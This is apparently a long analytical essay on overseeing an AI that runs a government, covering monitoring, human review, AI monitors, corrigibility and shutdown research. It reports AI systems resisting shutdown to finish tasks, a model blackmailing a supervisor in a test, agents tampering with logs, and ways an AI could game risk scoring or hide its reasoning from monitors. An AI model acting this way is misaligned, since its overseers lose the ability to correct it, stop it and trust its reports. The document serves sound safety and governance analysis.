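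Requiring more keyholders to agree can cause delay. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, a rule requiring any three of the five fails about 0.9 per cent of the time, but a rule requiring all five fails 41 per cent of the time. The off switch needs a different rule from the instructions, because a slow shutdown could be disastrous. One option is to let two people pause the system for a day and require parliament to approve anything longer. That limits how long a small group can use a shutdown to coerce the country, though even one day without an executive could do harm.

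Publishing the instructions would let the opposition and the press notice a change in hospital funding. Davidson and colleagues recommend this openness, and the Royal Commission wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions. But publishing everything would also show tax evaders what triggers an audit. A government could publish its policies and show the sensitive details only to judges and a parliamentary committee. Even then, citizens would have to trust that the published text matched the one in use, and a secret loyalty wouldn't appear in either.

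Outside auditors could check for both if they had direct access to the system. Robodebt is a warning against letting the audited department choose what auditors see. But auditors with full access are expensive and could leak secrets or be bribed, so they become another unelected group that somebody has to watch. Parliament could limit the danger by paying them from its own budget, replacing them regularly and letting them read the system but not change it.

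Courts are the only one of these bodies that can order the government to stop, but they are slow. If people appealed against one in every thousand of the invented country's administrative decisions, its courts would receive 100 cases a day. Judges would need the power to suspend a disputed method while they hear the case, and to rule on a faulty method for everyone it affects, even after the government has settled with the person who sued. An unjustified suspension could delay payments to thousands of people, so it would be safer to let a court halt the collection of disputed debts than to let it halt the payment of benefits.

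## Monitoring: what technicians can see and what they miss

Courts and auditors usually find a fault after it has done harm, but the fifty technicians in the invented country are supposed to find it while somebody can still stop it. Their chances depend partly on the AI's monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

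### Five things to inspect

Suppose the AI uses patients' private records to shorten hospital waiting lists, although the health minister has forbidden it to use them. Technicians could look for signs of this in the AI's decisions, the log of its actions, its written reasoning, the model's internal activity and the effects on the country.

An AI's order to move 300 patients to a less crowded hospital can be lawful, well argued and good for them without explaining how the AI chose the patients. Reading decisions works best for catching mistakes visible in the text, such as a reference to a repealed law, and for catching bad judgment when the reader knows the subject.

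A log of actions would probably expose the breach. Ordinary software can record every database an agent opens and every message it sends, so technicians could search the log for requests to the patient archive. The log must be kept where the AI can't alter it, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with theirs. But the log doesn't record why the AI took each action. If the AI is allowed to open the archive to arrange ambulances, a few extra requests will look normal.

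A model's written reasoning can reveal the purpose of its actions. Current models usually write out their steps before they act, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A technician reading it might find a line about using the records to pick patients who won't complain. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read this text outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

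That warning now looks justified. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute has tested new models for the properties that make them easier to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A state that relied on written reasoning to monitor its AI might have to redesign its monitoring for each new model.

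If the reasoning is incomplete, technicians can try to look inside the model. Between reading words and producing them, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity, which is also hard to decode, and presents a tool that turns them into text. Technicians can also use a probe, a small program trained to recognise a particular pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to appear when a model is deceiving someone. In principle, either tool could reveal that the AI had private records in mind when its written reasoning didn't mention them.

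These tools are useful but immature. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full account of how models work, but now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Anthropic already runs monitors that read models' internal activity, but Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from one would be a good reason to investigate a governing AI, but the other checks would still be needed when there was no alarm.

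The effects on the country matter most to its people, but in this case they would mislead the technicians, because waiting lists really would get shorter. Effects also take time to appear and have many causes. If deaths rise after the AI cuts a clinic's budget, the cause may be the cut or a bad flu season.

Yet some faults appear only across many decisions. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper on delegating work to AI agents, discusses judges in Virginia who saw the same risk scores for defendants but used their discretion in racially patterned ways. A later statistical study found the pattern, which nobody could have seen in any one defendant's sentence. The invented country would need an independent office to compile such statistics, because a governing AI that compiled them would be assessing its own work.

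Technicians would still need to monitor the AI even if it were tested before taking office, because models can behave differently in tests and in use. Sometimes they behave better in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is measuring. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

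### How much fifty people can check

If the technicians tried to read everything, they would have about 14 seconds for each decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science faced nearly the same time limit. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

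So the technicians have to sample. At 10 minutes a decision and 7 hours a day, one reviewer reads 42 decisions and fifty reviewers read 2,100, which is 2.1 per cent of the day's 100,000. Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 are seriously wrong, for example because they leave a disabled person without an income, and that reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the wrong decisions they see. If they choose decisions at random, the number they catch each day is

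10 × 0.021 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15

or about one a week. In the same week, about 69 serious errors get past them.

Hiring more people would be expensive. Reading every decision would take about 2,400 reviewers, and they would still miss three of the ten errors a day.

Reviewers also object to some correct decisions. If they object to 1 per cent of the correct decisions they read, they will raise 21 false objections a day, or about 140 for every real error they catch. Whoever receives the objections will soon stop taking them seriously.

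Random sampling works much better when one fault affects many people. If a faulty rule spoils 1,000 decisions a day, about 21 of them will turn up in the sample, and the reviewers will probably notice the fault on the first day. This assumes they know what a correct decision looks like. Reviewers who checked only whether Robodebt's software had averaged incomes correctly would have caught none of its false debts, however large their sample.

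One improvement is to read the riskiest decisions first. Suppose a program scores each decision by how unusual the case is and how much harm a mistake could do, and the 2,100 highest-scoring decisions include 6 of the 10 serious errors. The reviewers would catch 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 errors a day, or about 29 a week, and would raise only about five false objections for each real one.

The other four errors a day would go unnoticed, because nobody would read the decisions that scored as safe. They would probably occur in cases that look ordinary, such as a widow's pension that is far too low because of an outdated record. A misaligned AI might also learn how the scoring works. If every grant above €50,000 gets a high score, an AI that favoured a particular company could pay it four grants of €40,000.

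For both reasons, the reviewers should spend part of each day on decisions chosen at random. Suppose they read 1,600 decisions a day that were scored as risky, which contain half of the serious errors, and 500 chosen at random from the rest. The random sample would reveal a serious error that the scoring had missed only about once every eight weeks. That is very few errors for a quarter of their time, but without the sample they would have no direct evidence of what the scoring misses.

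### Why reviewers approve bad decisions

Reviewers may recognise fewer than the assumed 70 per cent of the errors they see. With random sampling, each reviewer would see a serious error about once every 238 working days, or roughly once a year. A reviewer who approved every decision without reading it would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

Automation bias is hard to prevent because people reasonably expect a system that is nearly always right to be right again, and so pay less attention to evidence that it is wrong. The bias can therefore get worse as the AI improves, even though the remaining errors may be just as harmful.

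Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume, without examining the assumption, that people can provide this oversight, and that evidence about groups such as police officers and judges suggests they mostly can't. The policies may therefore do harm by making a faulty system look safe and giving its owners someone to blame. Green proposes that agencies show that people can oversee a particular system before adopting it.

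In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each case, and Green acknowledges that when a technical fault made some scores wrong, the staff were less likely to follow those scores. They had other information about the families, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple procedures help people who lack that kind of knowledge. In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it answered 75 per cent of these questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which was meant to stop them from settling on its preferred answer too soon. This group did better than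 the other half on the questions that the model got wrong, but not overall.

That result is less encouraging for the invented country than it might seem. The model in the study was wrong on one question in four, so people who were more suspicious had plenty of errors to find. If a governing AI is seriously wrong once in 10,000 decisions, suspicious reviewers have far more chances to reject a correct decision.

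In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and researched them online. One group also received the model's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This weakens the case for relying on reviewers to look things up.

The model was old and the participants weren't officials, so we can't use these studies to predict how often a trained caseworker would miss an error in 2026. But they cast doubt on earlier, more hopeful findings. A 2022 experiment found that people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to this result. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy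 works less well as models become able to answer nearly every question the reviewer can.

A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This average effect disappeared when the analysis included only experiments from 2022 and 2023. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If a governing AI were better than its reviewers at most decisions, letting them overrule it freely would lower the average quality of its decisions. Oversight might still be worthwhile, because a state may accept more small mistakes to prevent a few disastrous ones.

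Making the AI explain itself is not a reliable remedy either. Lumbroso cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work with language models, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Lumbroso proposes that the AI state, for every important decision, what would have changed it, in a form that another person can test. For example, if the AI refuses a disability benefit on the grounds that the applicant can work, it could add that a doctor's report of a specific injury would have reversed the refusal. A reviewer could submit the same file with such a report and see whether the decision changes.

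Reviewers seem to do best when they have information that the AI lacks or a way to test its output. For a benefit refusal, that might mean phoning the applicant, as Australia's compliance officers did before Robodebt. This would take much longer than 10 minutes, and if each check took an hour, fifty people would manage only 350 a day. Even if they recognised 95 per cent of the errors they saw, random checks would catch only about one a month. Such careful checks make sense only for decisions that somebody already has a reason to doubt.

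### What reviewers need, and what the law requires

Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight that other researchers proposed. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Someone exhausted after reading 40 benefit decisions fails the third condition, however well trained they are. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions that the organisation has to meet, including providing time, resources and clear responsibilities. It warns that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

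The technicians would be qualified for only part of this work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting single outputs in real time, watching for faults across the whole system, and enforcing the rules. A technician could notice that the AI had begun to refuse twice as many claims from one region. A disability caseworker would be much better at judging one of those claims, and a lawyer would be much better at deciding whether the pattern was illegal. The invented country should therefore replace some of its fifty technicians with people who know the ministries' work, or hire such people in addition to the fifty.

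The power to intervene can be of little use if people suffer for using it. A reviewer who blocks a correct payment to 10,000 pensioners will make the news, but letting a bad decision through will usually go unnoticed. Managers can make this worse by rewarding reviewers for the number of reviews they complete, as Robodebt's managers did. Reviewers need some protection when they object in good faith and turn out to be wrong, although an official who blocks decisions carelessly shouldn't be immune.

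In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for public benefits, policing and asylum. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The people in charge must be able to:

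- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, except in some police and border work.

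Article 14 covers most of the conditions that researchers list, and is unusual in naming automation bias. But it mainly concerns what people must be able to do, and being able to overrule a decision doesn't help if nobody reads it. The article sets no minimum time for a review or share of decisions that people must read, so the invented country could install clear screens, a training course on automation bias and a stop button while 98 per cent of its decisions went unread. A court might well decide that such oversight wasn't effective.

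### Letting other AI systems do the checking

Only software can examine 100,000 decisions a day in any depth. A second AI could compare each one with the law and the applicant's file, and pass the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Suppose this monitor flags 95 per cent of seriously wrong decisions and 2 per cent of correct ones. It would send the reviewers about 2,010 decisions a day, which they have time to read. On average, 9.5 of these would be seriously wrong. If the reviewers still recognised 70 per cent of the errors, they would catch between six and seven a day, compared with one a week from a random sample.

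AI developers already typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) adds that governments and outside organisations use such monitors too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for the company's internal use, starting with probes that read activations, followed by an AI reviewer and automated investigations, and ending with a human response.

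A monitor also has to be switched on. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the system wasn't running at the time.

People would still have the tedious job of reviewing the hypothetical monitor's warnings. Only about one flagged decision in 210 would be seriously wrong, so reviewers would get used to dismissing the warnings. If they instead accepted every warning, they would block 2,000 correct decisions a day. Either way, the outcome would depend heavily on the monitor, and the state would need reasons to trust it.

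The monitor should be easier to trust than the governing AI because it has a narrower task, can't spend money or issue orders, and doesn't have to be as capable. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weaker model got better at monitoring a stronger one when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning. A government could therefore monitor its governing AI with an older model that researchers understand well. This approach would become harder if governing AIs stopped writing down their important reasoning.

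Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 5 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05). If both were copies of the governing AI, they might miss the same 5 per cent, and they might also let pass behaviour they would have engaged in themselves. Models from different companies would be safer, but they are unlikely to be fully independent because companies train them on much of the same text and sometimes with similar methods.

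Errors can also compound unnoticed in a chain of monitors. Lumbroso argues that an agent whose success depends on approval will check its work against what it expects its supervisor to approve, rather than against the task. If another AI supervises the supervisor, the supervisor can do the same. A minister might then receive a report about hospitals that every layer had approved but nobody had checked against conditions in an actual hospital.

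People can limit this by testing the monitors with planted errors. If officials slipped 50 fake decisions into the day's work, all wrong in known ways, they could measure how many the monitor flagged and how many of those the reviewers then recognised. The fakes would also give each reviewer an error to find roughly every day instead of about once a working week, which might keep them alert. Officials would have to make sure no fake decision took effect. They would also have to keep the fakes realistic, since a capable monitor might recognise them and be stricter with them than with real cases. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

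A monitor also needs a definition of error. If the governing AI cuts the budget for rural clinics, a monitoring AI can check the arithmetic, the legal basis and whether the stated reasons match the evidence. Its instructions determine whether it should flag the cut as too harsh. The people who write those instructions would have much the same hidden influence as those who configure the governing AI, and would need the same checks. If one team wrote both sets of instructions, the monitor could approve whatever that team wanted the governing AI to do.

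## Shutdown: would the system accept being switched off?

Suppose a monitor's alarm convinces officials in the invented country that their AI has favoured one company for months, and they decide to switch it off. Most software would do nothing to prevent this. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people can shut it down and can't stop them. A governing AI would know about the switch, at least from reading the law that created it, and could interfere by copying itself to another ministry's servers or promising a technician a promotion. It could also warn the health minister that a shutdown would stop payments to hospitals, and that warning might be true.

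Whether the switch works therefore depends partly on what the AI wants. Even an AI without feelings can want something in the relevant sense. As Thornley explains, it only has to act as if it wants something, as MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with people who are trying to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions:

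- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An AI can meet some of these conditions and fail others. It might stop as soon as anyone presses the switch, but fail to mention that the backup switch is broken. A governing AI would also probably create many agents to do its work, and shutting it down would achieve little if they kept running.

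The shutdown problem, in Thornley's version, is the narrower problem of designing an AI that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, a program that did nothing would be a solution.

Soares and colleagues show that if people reward an AI for shutting down, the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the AI expects to earn 100 points by governing until the end of the year. If a shutdown earns it only 20, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If a shutdown earns it 150, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something terrible. A reward of exactly 100 removes both motives, but it also leaves the AI with no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

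Adding a penalty for tampering doesn't solve the problem either. The AI would still gain by avoiding shutdown, so it would have a reason to look for methods the penalty didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. They would rather build an AI that never has a motive to avoid shutdown.

### Why would an AI want to stay on?

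If a government tells an AI to shorten hospital waiting lists, the AI can't do so once it is switched off. Preventing a shutdown therefore helps it achieve that goal, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to a wide range of goals, so many researchers expect capable AIs to resist shutdown unless they are designed not to.

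In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an AI may be unlikely to take an action that would serve one of its goals, because its goals may conflict. If it aims both to shorten waiting lists and to respect people's wishes, resisting an order to stop would serve the first aim but violate the second. Nobody can tell whether it would resist without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly criticises a mathematical version of the argument, on the grounds that what an AI would do under most possible goals reveals little about what it will do with the goals it has.

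Another mathematical version, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, no matter how that goal would make it behave in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible. An AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never come across one. Similarly, an AI that has learned to stop when people ask would probably stop in some situations that are new to it.

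These objections show that the argument needs more premises, but Thorstad mainly disputes a larger claim, that it would be hard to shut down an AI whose actions were leading to an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. Thorstad points out that such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an AI might have, so the AI could have its own reasons to stop. That reply doesn't help much with a governing AI, because officials might want to switch it off for something less serious, such as favouring one company, and carrying on would harm few of its goals.

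### The off-switch game

Making an AI unsure what people want can give it a reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI that wants what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The AI can carry out a policy immediately, switch itself off, or propose the policy and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the AI off.

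Suppose the policy is to close a port. The AI thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the closure is worth +10 to the country and a 0.2 probability that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

while switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits and the person always judges correctly, the good closure goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The AI prefers to wait because the person knows something it doesn't. If the person presses the switch, the AI can conclude that the closure was a bad idea.

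People make mistakes, though. If the person errs at rate *e*, both by blocking good policies and by allowing bad ones, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the person is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8 and the AI defers, but if they are wrong four times in ten, waiting is worth 3.2 and the AI does better by bypassing them.

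The more confident the AI is, the less human error it tolerates. If it is 99 per cent sure that the closure is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only to someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain of a policy's value will defer only to a person who never errs. They don't regard this as a defect in every case, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

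A competent governing AI might regard its overseers in much the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the person to make one kind of mistake more often than the other, so the game can be applied to the invented country's reviewers. In the earlier examples, one decision in 10,000 was seriously wrong, and reviewers recognised 70 per cent of the wrong decisions they read and objected to 1 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose that a correct decision is worth +10 and a wrong one −20, and that an objection blocks the decision. Mistaken objections then lower the average value of a decision by about 0.1, while catching errors raises it by only 0.0014. An AI that cared only about the country's welfare would therefore want to get rid of the reviewers.

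By the AI's own calculation, the reviewers would be worth keeping only if a wrong decision did more than about 140 times as much harm as a correct one did good. Some decisions, such as whether to deport a refugee, meet that threshold. But the AI would be the one estimating the harm, and it might be wrong in exactly the cases where people would want to stop it.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a related objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but isn't sure how. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty doesn't extend to the goal itself, which is where the mistake lies.

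### When the AI knows more than its overseers

In the original game, the person knows whether the policy is good. A minister supervising a governing AI often wouldn't know this, because the AI would have read millions of records that the minister hadn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

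In their example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
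|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the user's best response is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The user and the AI do better if the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So in the best plan for both, the AI bypasses the user half the time, even though the user reasons perfectly and the two want the same thing.

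If the AI asks first, a user with version 1.0 who can't see the code has to refuse all code to avoid a crash, including code that would have worked. Similarly, a health minister who can't read the hospital records behind a proposed port closure might sensibly refuse any closure that looks drastic. An AI that could see an outbreak spreading would then have a reason to close the port without asking, even if it had the same goals as the minister.

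Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows. Giving the person more information never makes the best joint outcome worse, but in some cases it leads the AI to defer less often. One reason is that asking signals what the AI has seen, and new information can change how the two sides use that signal. Limited communication between them can have the same effect. Ministers should still get good briefings, but a two-page summary of a million records wouldn't guarantee that the AI waited for their answer.

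### Thornley's theorem

The AI in the off-switch game at least shares people's aims. Thornley doesn't assume this. In his model, an AI can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it or try to cause them to press it. These actions affect only the probability of a press. The theorem states that an AI will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it shuts down. The proof makes six assumptions about the AI:

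- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and chooses by predicting what it would do next.
- It cares about the consequences of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.
- If it finds two prospects equally good, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
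- If it prefers one prospect to another, it also prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 to staying on and 0 to shutting down. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that people will press the off button if it does nothing, and a 10 per cent chance if it interferes. Doing nothing has an expected value of 5 and interfering has an expected value of 9, so it interferes.

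An AI that didn't care whether it stayed on would avoid this result, but Thornley argues that a useful AI will usually care. For example, an AI might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the AI can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. In all the others, it has a reason to care about when it shuts down.

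Thornley also proves that the more patient an AI is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button later. A government has to plan pensions and power stations decades ahead, and the patience that would make an AI suitable for that work would also give it a stronger motive to interfere with its own shutdown.

The easiest assumption to challenge is that the AI doesn't care about tampering. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to stay on but prefer to stop when people ask. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which could persuade the AI to stop.

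Thornley considers training an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but it would be hard to know whether the training had worked. Tampering is a complicated idea that could cover anything from cutting a cable to giving a misleading briefing, and researchers can't predict an AI's behaviour well enough to be confident that it would avoid every form of it in every likely situation. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't prove that real AIs will resist shutdown. But before handing over its executive, a state would need good evidence that its AI wouldn't resist, and Thornley gives reasons to think such evidence will be hard to get.

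Thornley hopes to avoid the problem by designing AIs that cannot rank some outcomes against each other at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours incomplete preferences of this sort, and combines them with the kind of uncertainty found in the off-switch game.

### A proof of corrigibility and its conditions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five goals in a strict order: defer to people, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid actions that close off future options and, last, do its job. The value of doing the job has an upper limit, so no success at work can make up for disobedience.

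Nayebi proves that in a single round, an AI with these goals will wait for a person's decision, leave the switch working and send only truthful messages. This holds even when the AI and the person have different information, a case where the result from the simpler off-switch game no longer holds. Over many rounds, and for AIs that create other AIs, the proof sets an upper limit on the probability of a violation. That limit is above zero and depends on how accurately the AI has learned its five goals and how well it plans.

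This is an advance because it gives developers a specific design to aim for, but its assumptions are harder to meet in a government than in the model. The AI in the proof waits for a person before it acts, but the invented country's technicians don't have time to approve each decision. People could approve general policies instead, but the AI would then apply them without waiting, which the proof doesn't cover.

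Nayebi also shows that a corrigible AI can do more harm than good, since an obedient system may propose bad policies to people who approve them. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi assumes that the overseer always switches the AI off when that looks better than letting it act, and that being off does no harm on average. Automation bias makes the first assumption doubtful. The second may be false if the AI pays the country's pensions and nobody else can.

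The proof covers the AI as its developers designed it, but someone might tamper with it later. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every AI that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Inspectors could still certify an AI's behaviour over a limited number of steps, so a government could repeat the check regularly instead of relying on a single certificate.

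### What happened when people told models to stop

Researchers have tested whether AI models resist shutdown in practice. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. The models requested each new problem by running a command. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

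Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the prompt included an explanation that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

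Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. According to Thorstad, they clarified the instructions further, telling the models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to request problems. The models complied even when they learned that a more capable system would replace them.

These results suggest that the models were trying to finish their assignment and had no strong drive to survive. Thorstad adds that the original experiment involved one harmless task, and that only one of the thirteen models resisted stubbornly. This is good evidence against the idea that current AIs generally resist shutdown in order to survive. It is less reassuring for a governing AI, which would always be in the middle of some assignment. An AI that kept running to complete a pension reform would still be disobeying the order to shut down, and officials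 in an emergency might not word that order as carefully as researchers do after several attempts.

Those models date from 2025. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones by inserting shutdown requests into records of software work, some from standard tests and some from real developers' sessions. Across 63,000 trials, the requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the token budget was nearly exhausted. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

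The researchers also ran versions without the signature check. In some of these, they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read as it worked, so the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for the set of tasks that produced the most resistance.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
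|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fake shutdown requests matter a great deal for a government. If an AI stops whenever it reads a convincing order to stop, anyone who can put text in front of it can shut down the executive, perhaps by typing the order into a tax return. If it ignores every order it can't verify, a minister without the right credentials can't stop it during a real emergency. Requiring a digital signature on shutdown orders reduces both risks, but it makes the people who hold the signing keys very powerful.

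In about 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model kept working after confirming that the order was genuine. Finishing the work was again a common reason. When Kimi K3 received a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop immediately, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the standard tests, most of the models that failed to comply issued their next command without openly refusing, so technicians watching only for refusals would have missed them.

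The two best models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, each failed in at most 0.3 per cent of cases in every setting where they could check the signature. But a governing AI might consist of many agents. If 1,000 of them received a shutdown order and each had a 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring it, about three would carry on. At Qwen's rate of 11.7 per cent, about 117 would. Technicians could probably track down three agents and cut off their access within minutes, but 117 could do a lot of damage in that time.

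These figures measure whether a model obeys a shutdown request after receiving it. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an AI that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. They suggest that future tests should let agents influence whether anyone makes the request.

An earlier experiment that Thorstad describes was closer to this. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. One contrived scenario can't establish how often this would happen in practice. But a governing AI would have access to far more compromising information, such as ministers' tax returns, and it would usually have subtler options than blackmail, such as sending slightly over-optimistic daily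 reports to the people who could switch it off.

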